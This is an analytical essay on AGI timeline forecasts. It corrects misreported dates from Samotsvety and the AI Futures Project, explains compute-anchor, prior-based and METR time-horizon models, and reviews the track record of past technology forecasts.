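According to Dilmegani's page, Samotsvety updated its forecast in January 2026 to a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. These are exactly the averages that Samotsvety published after its meeting on 21 January 2023. The wrong date makes the 10% chance by 2026, which was a three-year forecast, look like a forecast for the next few months.

Other sites repeated the error. ABC Money, which cites AIMultiple's collection of 9,800 predictions, lists the forecast as "Samotsvety Forecasting (Jan 2026)". TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) goes further and describes the 2023 figures as a marked acceleration since 2022. Dilmegani and TechBullion also report that the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The survey's combined result was 2047, and 2040 matches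 only the answers from the half of respondents who saw one version of the question.

TechBullion also writes that the "median expert estimate" has fallen to 2033. The experts it refers to are volunteers on Metaculus, a public website, and 2033 is their median forecast. Someone who read all three articles could easily believe that several groups of specialists had examined the evidence in early 2026 and settled on the 2030s or early 2040s.

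### Gartner, Elon University and Karpathy

Gartner is the best-known analyst firm connected with the date. Every year it places new technologies on its Hype Cycle, a curve on which expectations rise to a peak, collapse and then recover to a "Plateau of Productivity", where organisations routinely get value from the technology. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025) reports that AGI moved backwards on the curve in the 2025 edition and that Gartner still rated it more than ten years from the plateau.

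Ten years from 2025 is 2035, but "more than ten years" fits 2100 as well as it fits 2036. The rating also concerns widespread use, so a first AGI in 2030 would be consistent with it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, were already on sale in 2025, for example, and Gartner still put them two to five years from the plateau. AGI had the same rating in 2024, so the earliest year the rating allowed moved from 2034 to 2035 even if no one at Gartner changed their mind. Gartner (2026) does not mention AGI in its public summary of this year's Hype Cycle for AI, which is mostly about controlling AI agents and what they cost.

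In autumn 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future centre at Elon University in North Carolina (which has no connection with Elon Musk) canvassed 328 people it called "experts and analysts". It asked whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 who answered, 45% thought it likely, 49% thought it unlikely and 6% didn't know. The organisers chose the year 2040, so the result can't show which year respondents would have chosen. The near-even split suggests a typical date of about 2040 or a little later for a *consensus*, which might come some years after AGI itself.

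Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AGI to take a full decade because he thought current AI agents were not close to general ability. TechBullion quoted him in early 2026, which puts the date at about 2035. Unlike Gartner's rating and the Elon University canvass, this is a prediction that AGI will arrive in the mid-2030s, but it is one person's rough estimate and includes no probabilities.

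### The 2034 reports

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had pushed back his forecasts. Other papers carried the story, including the Irish Examiner in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to TechCentral.ie, Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Later accounts did not distinguish superintelligence from AGI. On 12 October 2026, Voss wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034, but the same article also gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence.

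The forecasters had published a correction within weeks of the original story. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the reporters had taken their new date from the group's website. By default, the site showed the output of a model using the settings of Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, who expects slower progress. Some reporters then compared this output with the scenario's 2027, which was the team's single most likely year, not its median. Because the comparison mixed two people's forecasts and two different statistics, it made the change look much bigger than it was.

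When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, so it had moved by about two and a half years, not seven. A commenter under another copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked whether the team had contacted the newspapers. The team had written to each of them, and the only one that replied denied any error.

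The reports were nearly right about Lifland. His median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July 2025 and January 2035 in January 2026. Of the dates behind the mid-2030s claim, his January 2026 median comes closest to what the phrase implies, because it falls in the right year and comes from an analyst with a published method and a clear definition of AGI (an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

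Both have since shortened their timelines much further. In October 2026 Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reported that Kokotajlo gave superintelligence about a 50% chance by 2029, so the claim that he had pushed AGI back to 2034 was badly out of date when Voss repeated it. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human ones. The main reason for the forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Lifland's previous median for this milestone was about 2030, and quotes the team's chances of 35–65% for AGI before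 2028.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI completes in real work are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the dates may move later again, as they did in 2025.

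### Current dates

A leader's forecast can change quickly, as Demis Hassabis's did. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could still be five to ten years away, which allowed for 2035. By May 2026 he was saying around 2030, and by October he was saying 2028 or 2029. Elon Musk has kept forecasting a date no more than about two years away. NDTV recalls that in 2024 he expected an AI smarter than the smartest human "next year, within two years". In January 2026 he expected AGI by the end of the year, and that November he announced that superintelligence had arrived.

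Ray Kurzweil's date for AGI is the steadiest, but sources differ on what it is. Gartner reports it as 2029. Dilmegani reports it as 2032, revised from 2045, on a page that treats AGI and "the singularity" as the same thing. Kurzweil separates the two, and 2045 is his date for the singularity, when machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence.

Some recent forecasts give a date for AGI without defining it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich grades his predictions every year but has given no criterion for grading this one. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among those who forecast later dates. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast discussion with Kokotajlo, he gave 2040 as his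 median for full automation.

| Group | Forecaster | Date | What arrives | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Elon Musk, xAI | Already here | Superintelligence | November 2026 |
| | Jensen Huang, NVIDIA | Already here | AGI, undefined | September 2026 |
| | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2027, or within a few years | AI better than humans at almost everything | January 2026 |
| | Sam Altman, OpenAI | As early as 2028 | Superintelligence | February 2026 |
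| | Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 50% by 2028 | AI that reliably does every cognitive task an average person can | January 2026 |
| | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2028 or 2029 | AGI, no test given | October 2026 |
| Futurists | Ray Kurzweil | 2029 | AGI | Long-standing |
| Analysts | *State of AI Report* | 2027 | AGI, undefined | 8 October 2026 |
| | Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 10 November 2026 |
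| | Gartner | After 2035 | Widespread productive use of AGI | September 2025 |
| Researchers | Andrej Karpathy | About 2035 | AGI | By early 2026 |
| | Ege Erdil | 2040 | Full automation | 27 November 2026 |
| Crowds and teams | Metaculus | November 2030 | One system that passes four tests, one of them robotic | 26 October 2026 |
| | Manifold | 2036 (average) | The same four tests | April 2026 |
| | Samotsvety | 2041 (average of medians) | AI that passes a demanding Turing test | 21 January 2023 |
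| Surveys and panels | AI researchers, AI Impacts | 2042 | HLMI | December 2024 |
| | LEAP superforecasters | 2047 | AGI, if the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | April–May 2026 |
| | LEAP experts | 2050 | The same | April–May 2026 |

Most of the dates fall either before 2031 or after 2039. The few in between are Karpathy's rough decade, Gartner's minimum for widespread use and a market with 23 traders. Averaging across the groups still tends to give a date near 2035. For instance, the midpoint between Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey is 2036. The average may be a sensible hedge for someone who can't decide which group to believe, but it would be wrong to report it as either group's view.

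### A comfortable ten years

In November 2025, when 2035 was at its most popular, TBPN Digest's *Tech community converges on 2035 as AGI consensus date* (2025) suggested that the date was convenient. The digest, which summarises a technology talk show and offers no data, notes that ten years matches the life of a venture-capital fund and is soon enough to sound serious without requiring anyone to change their plans. It adds that people who truly expected AGI in three years would be starting hedge funds or working in AI laboratories rather than writing blogs about it.

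The Metaculus median and Lifland's median have not stayed about ten years away, moving a year later every year, as they would if forecasters chose a date for comfort. The Metaculus median was about 50 years away in 2020, and between December 2024 and October 2026 it ranged from four years to seven and a half. Lifland's was 39 years away in 2021, 14 in January 2024, six in April 2025, about ten in late 2025 and nine in January 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo do both seem to have favoured round numbers when AGI looked remote. Lifland's earliest medians were 2060 and 2050, and Kokotajlo's were 2070 and 2050, though both of Kokotajlo's were reconstructed later from other probabilities. Once their dates came within fifteen years, they chose years like 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2038 as readily as 2030 or 2035.

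The claim about blogs is wrong for the best-known example, Kokotajlo. His median forecast has put AGI within five years for most of the time since late 2022, and he has published forecasts and scenarios about AI since leaving OpenAI in 2024.

The explanation works better for looser statements. Karpathy's "decade", Gartner's "more than ten years" and Hassabis's "five to ten years" are all round intervals, and counted from late 2025, each starts or ends around 2035. Dilmegani lists Altman as predicting AGI "by 2035" based on a 2024 remark about "a few thousand days", but three thousand days would end in 2032 or 2033, and reaching 2035 takes four thousand. Comfort probably isn't the main reason even in these cases, because people who are unsure tend to give round intervals, and a journalist who adds ten years to 2025 will get 2035 whatever the speaker had in mind.

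The opposing view is that 2035 was popular because separate methods led to it, which would be good evidence for the date. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in August 2026 about the automated coder, a nearer milestone, when three ways of calculating its date gave almost the same answer. The AI Futures Project conceded in a footnote that its forecasters might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

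The case for 2035 is weaker because the sources overlap. Lifland contributed to Samotsvety's discussion, and both he and Kokotajlo have forecast on Metaculus. Samotsvety based its definition on a Metaculus question, and one of the Manifold markets is a copy of another. The forecasters also read the same news and saw the same disappointing results in 2025. The Irish Examiner reported that Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that many people had pushed their dates back that year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

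A more serious problem is that the methods were used to predict different things. Passing a Turing test, building a robot that can assemble a model car, matching top experts and reaching widespread business use should not all happen in the same year. If one forecaster gives 2035 for the Turing test and another gives it for full expert-level AI, they disagree about how fast the technology is moving.

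## Dates calculated from models of AI progress

Some forecasters calculate their dates from a model of how inputs such as the price of computing power lead to AGI. They still have to guess many of the inputs, but anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how far the date moves.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative" AI would arrive. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, defines transformative AI as AI capable of changing society at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Cotra used the amount of computation it took evolution to produce general intelligence in humans as a guide to how much an AI would need in training.

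Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes Cotra's method in a review of such models. Cotra began with several "anchors" for how much computation transformative AI would require. One is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, which could be as low as 10²⁴ operations. Another is the computation evolution performed on the way to the human brain, which could be as high as 10⁵². Others start from the size of the brain or the genome. She weighted the anchors to produce a probability distribution for the computation required. Then she projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, accounting for increased spending on training, cheaper chips, and better algorithms that get the same result from less computation. In her model, the chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that a developer can afford the required computation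 by then.

This gave an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

Suppose, as an invented example, that training needs 10³² operations and a developer can afford 10²⁴ today. Higher spending and cheaper chips together triple the affordable number each year, and better algorithms raise its effective value by a further 30%, so it grows 3.9-fold a year. At that rate, the developer reaches the requirement in 13.5 years. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds 1.7 years. The lowest anchor (lifetime) and the highest (evolution) are 28 factors of ten apart, so two forecasters who agree about every trend in the industry can still give dates 47 years apart if each relies on a different one of these anchors.

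The trend estimates in these models can also be wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, which is quoted in a comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's article *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He judged that she had been close on spending and the price of computation, but that algorithms had improved by 200% a year, not the 30% she had assumed. She had taken her rate mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task. In the invented example, raising the rate from 30% to 200% a year brings the date forward by five years.

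Cotra revised her forecast in 2022 to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. According to Epoch AI, she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and become more confident that scaling up existing methods would reach it. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She was describing where one line of evidence leads if nothing interrupts it, so the remark shouldn't replace 2040 as her median.

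The calculation can only give the year when someone could afford the computation. It doesn't show that anyone will know how to use it.

### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, asked what chance a person should give to AGI if they knew only when research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it hadn't succeeded yet. He deliberately left out nearly everything known about how AI works.

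The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* failed trials, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. With no trials yet, that is 50%, which is absurd for the first year of AI research. Davidson therefore chose a much lower probability for the first trial. If this is 1/*N*, a simple version of his rule gives the next trial, after *n* failures, a chance of

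1/(*N* + *n*)

and gives at least one success in the next *k* trials a chance of

*k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

Suppose each calendar year from 1956, when the field began, is a trial, and the first year had a 1-in-300 chance of producing AGI. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 8.9%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. Laplace's original rule gives 20%.

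The definition of a trial matters about as much. Research effort has grown quickly, so a trial could be defined as a fixed amount of research rather than a year. If the 16 years after 2020 contain as much research as the previous 64, they count as 64 trials instead of 16, and the probability rises from 4.2% to 15%.

Davidson combined several versions of the rule. Epoch AI gives the result as a 6% chance of AGI by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, so the median falls after 2100. These numbers are better as a starting estimate than as a forecast, because they don't reflect anything AI systems have learned to do since 1956.

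### Inside and outside views

Epoch AI sorts models of AI progress into two types. Inside-view models use details of the technology, such as the growth of computing power, while outside-view models use base rates and other broad historical patterns. Epoch AI's review covers five models, with forecasts made before the current generation of AI systems. The outside-view models gave much later dates than the inside-view ones.

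| Model | What the modeller estimates | View | Median | Average weight from Epoch's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | When training computation becomes affordable | Inside | 2052 | 50% |
| Whole brain emulation | When a computer can run a scanned human brain | Inside | 2064 | 3% |
| Semi-informative priors | Chance of success after a run of failures | Outside | After 2100 | 28% |
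| Phase transitions | When the economy next moves to a much more productive mode | Outside | After 2100 | 16% |
| Insights | How many of the necessary discoveries remain | Outside | After 3000 | 3% |

Averaging the five with these weights gives a median of 2089. The weights are the staff's opinions about which models to trust, and they varied a lot. One person gave biological anchors 42%, while another gave them 83%. Forecasts based on judgement rather than an explicit model, including those from Samotsvety and Metaculus, had a combined median of 2045, much closer to the inside-view dates.

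Outside-view models give late dates because they spread a lot of probability over the coming centuries. Epoch AI interprets these late arrivals as futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. An inside-view model built on current trends gives such futures little probability. Allowing for them is an advantage of the outside view, but the one input to biological anchors that is known to have been badly wrong made the date too late. Sarma and colleagues find that models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, but warn that nobody independent has validated the influential ones.

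### Extrapolating the time horizon

The most widely used calculation today starts from what AI systems can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve to the system's success rate against task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%. Task length here means the time a person takes, though the AI may finish in minutes.

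Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (about four and a half months) in 2025. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's two lead forecasters were using doubling times of four and four and a half months.

To get a date, a forecaster also has to decide how long the horizon must be. The number of doublings needed is log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon). In May 2026 the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings.

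| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 |
| Thirty work-years (60,000 hours) | 14.2 | February 2031 | September 2034 |

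Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date for a one-year horizon by more than two years. Tripling the required horizon adds only about six months at the faster pace and eleven at the slower one, because it takes 1.6 more doublings. Until April 2026, Kokotajlo required a three-year horizon. He then cut the requirement to one year, which makes the date half a year earlier in this simple calculation. The growth rate therefore affects the date much more than whether a coder needs a one-year or a three-year horizon.

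The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one work-year in June 2028, a year earlier than with equal doublings. If each takes 10% longer, it does so in February 2031. All three curves start with a four-month doubling, so a few months of data would hardly distinguish them.

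The accelerating curve's doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. The requirement therefore hardly affects the date. Even a coder that had to handle tasks of any length would arrive before the end of the decade, whereas on the steady curve it would never arrive.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model builds on this extrapolation, but it tracks "effective compute" instead of time alone. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted upwards for improvements in software. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and they originally based this estimate on the time-horizon trend. The model then runs many simulations, with different inputs, of the growth in computing power, human research labour and AI's contribution to AI research.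 The probability that the coder arrives by a given year is the share of simulations in which it has arrived by then. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed part of the forecast's long tail of late dates to slower growth in computing power and human labour further into the future.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They wrote that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough, and that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. They added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder and combined all three, using weights that each forecaster chose.

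They give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

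The current uplift is the weakest input. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An earlier METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 would put the date in spring 2030, with everything else the same. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, delays the date by less than four months.

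The doubling time rests partly on the same staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project argues that even if staff exaggerate, the growth is real unless they have begun to exaggerate much more. That is fair, but the two surveys don't cover comparable people, since the earlier figure comes from the thirty staff who used the company's coding tool most.

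The third method uses revenue. So far the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship until revenue reaches the level they expect of a company with an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

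The forecasters adjust the model's results to reach their own forecasts. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He did the same with the previous model, whose median date for a "superhuman coder" was December 2028. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks was the better forecast. Halstead thought the new model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high, and cut it to 60%. Kokotajlo changed the model's date by only a month, to allow for how closely events had followed the *AI 2027* scenario.

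In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier. A reader commenting under a copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noticed that the two forecasts weren't getting closer as the predicted dates approached. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning", and Kokotajlo said it was causing him angst. They share a model and most of their evidence, so their forecasts differ because they choose different inputs and adjustments.

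### The November forecast

The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has superseded both medians, since a company that no longer needs human researchers presumably won't need human programmers either. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to arrive at 2027.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations that match the current AI speed-up | February 2027 |
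| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from METR's report on one company, Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace there had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November.

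Either something unlikely happened, or the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. The forecasters looked for errors in the model, reached no firm conclusion, and then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound, but the February date comes from a small and unusual group of simulations in a model whose predictions had just differed sharply from that estimate. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

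Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then redacted the most important data as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise the old rate of progress.

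The AI Futures Project did not say explicitly until August that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Its documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

### From test tasks to all work

METR can score its tasks automatically, but much real work has vague goals and no clear test of success. Naam argues that benchmarks therefore favour the kind of work AI does best. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives time horizons about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.

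A fixed gap of this size would delay the coder by only about six months at four months per doubling, because starting from a third of METR's horizon has the same effect as tripling the requirement. A growing gap would cause a much longer delay, because the horizon for real work would be doubling more slowly. If that horizon started at a third of METR's and doubled every seven months, it would reach one year in September 2032 instead of June 2029. Redwood Research saw no sign that the gap was growing rapidly. Naam thinks it is, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question.

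METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A one-year requirement is 125 times that long, so nobody can yet check most of the extrapolated curve. In April the AI Futures Project still called the METR trend the best single piece of evidence about coding automation, though it accepted that the trend had flaws. The project's later move to coding uplift partly addresses both objections, because uplift concerns real work and isn't limited by a list of tasks. But the forecasters lost some accuracy by making this change, because they now rely more on what employees say about their own productivity.

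Even a perfect forecast of the automated coder would not settle when AGI will arrive. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but argues that it covers only the automation of AI research. In the AI Futures model, AI that beats top experts in every field is a further milestone of that research. People who expect AGI much later usually dispute this step, because they think progress in other fields will depend on data that AI researchers, human or automated, can't produce in a laboratory. For example, a researcher in a data centre can run a thousand coding experiments overnight, but can't learn how a hospital or a negotiation works that way.

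The modellers allow for some delay. Lifland expects modelling data properly to push the dates back "a bit". The August version added the time needed to retrain a model after each software improvement, which makes a very fast rise less likely. Halstead gives a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck makes the step from automated coder to expert-level AI take at least six months. In most of his simulations, he also caps that step at two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. He chose these limits by judgement, and METR's report contains no evidence about whether they are right.

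## How analysts and futurists have scored on technology in general

Most AGI forecasts are for years that haven't come yet, though some early predictions of human-level AI have already failed. Older predictions about other technologies offer a longer track record, and several people have scored them. One reviewer judged only 3% of a well-known futurist's predictions to be right, while a study of military forecasts found 89% right on its most generous measure. Much of the difference comes from what each reviewer counted as right.

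### Methods and time spans

In 2011 the Tauri Group, an American consultancy now called BryceTech, scored 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Carie Mullins, an engineer at the firm, extended the work in an August 2012 report. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes that report. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the original project's results in a journal article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013).

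The group counted a forecast as right if the event missed the predicted year, early or late, by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By the same rule, a 2026 forecast that AGI would arrive in 2036 would be right if AGI came between 2033 and 2039.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the hit rates from the journal article. Forecasts of up to ten years were right 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%. The longer forecasts did worse even though they were allowed a larger error. A two-year forecast counted as right if it came within about seven months, and a fifteen-year forecast if it came within four and a half years.

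Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the time span and the method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert opinion was best at predicting whether it would happen. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they couldn't explain why from their data.

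Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson built their AI forecasting models, then paid for a follow-up on long-term forecasts only. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. All looked at least ten years ahead, and they covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins's team could establish what had happened for 435 of them, and 152 of those (35%) were right under the 30% rule.

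| Method | Forecasts marked | Right | Reports they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Describing a trend without numbers | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

The ranking is only weak evidence that calculated AGI dates are more reliable than surveys of researchers. Nearly all the expert opinions came from a single report, a 1964 study by RAND, and members of one panel share assumptions, so their forecasts don't amount to 61 independent tests. Forecasts based on measured trends varied widely in accuracy. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 68% right, while a United Nations report on agriculture got 20% with the same kind of method. With so few reports, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the quality of the report or the difficulty of its subject.

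Mullins also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimated would be right 21% of the time. For expert opinion, her own figures don't support this. After she removed some outliers, the experts were right 17% of the time. Her statistical test asked whether a method was clearly *worse* than guessing, and the experts' result wasn't bad enough to prove that. Failing to prove that a method is worse than guessing is different from showing that it is better. The other methods in the table did score well above 21%, but this benchmark depends on assumptions about how a guesser would choose dates. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, writes that he doesn't find it convincing, in Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

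The two projects got different results for long-range forecasts. In the 2018 study, ten-year forecasts were right 34% of the time, those of 11 to 20 years 33%, and those of more than 20 years 36%. These rates are much higher than the earlier 14%, and the study's wider range of subjects doesn't explain the gap, because its technology forecasts alone scored 37%. Open Philanthropy had picked the reports partly for their analytical rigour, which may have raised the score. The 14% figure is weak evidence that forecasts more than ten years ahead are hopeless.

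Both projects found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. But Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, which covered 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. The comparison therefore leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, which predicted things that never happened. For example, a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2000 would still be left out.

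The same measure makes RAND's experts look too cautious. Their predictions that came true did so about six years early on average. But some of the predicted events may have happened before the panel met. In 1964, for example, the panel predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had entered service in 1942. Mullins's team suspected that they were misreading such forecasts, but the wording was too vague to help much.

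### Computers and everything else

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computing did better than others, but couldn't explain why. A study of one famous book found the same pattern. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of technologists and futurists to rate them. The panel judged fewer than half to be both good and timely. About 80% of those in computers and communication passed, compared with less than 50% in the other eight fields combined.

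Albright's explanation was that in 1967 computers were already getting more capable and cheaper at a fairly regular rate, so a forecaster could extend those trends and ask what they would make possible.

Mullins gave the same book a lower score, 12 right out of 32. She used a different selection of forecasts, included subjects other than technology and applied the 30% rule instead of a panel's judgement. Someone who wanted to praise or criticise Kahn could choose whichever score suited them, though neither is wrong.

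Kott and Perconti, two senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a similar advantage for information technology. They collected 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s:

- a magazine article that gathered forecasts from many places;
- a report by a defence think tank;
- a book by Michael O'Hanlon, published by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation;
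- the findings of an army planning project;
- a war novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer.

Ten army scientists marked the predictions independently, each skipping subjects they didn't know well. A prediction counted as entirely right if, anywhere in the world, the technology had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use. The scientists could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true". Kott and Perconti then settled the disagreements, usually in favour of the majority view.

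The average score was 0.76. Sensors scored 0.95 and electronic warfare 0.94, but weapons fired at visible targets only 0.50. Information technologies averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for technologies with mainly physical effects. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004 if half-true predictions count as successes and 0.035 if they don't).

The 76% average and the 14% figure come from studies with different scoring rules. Under the Tauri rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would have to come true between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, so a weapon that passed its tests in 1998 counted as a success. They also required only a working example, whereas many technology forecasts are about widespread use. They discarded the vaguest statements before scoring and changed "possible, if research succeeds" to "will be available". This rewording could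 have lowered the score, since it treated hedged guesses as firm predictions.

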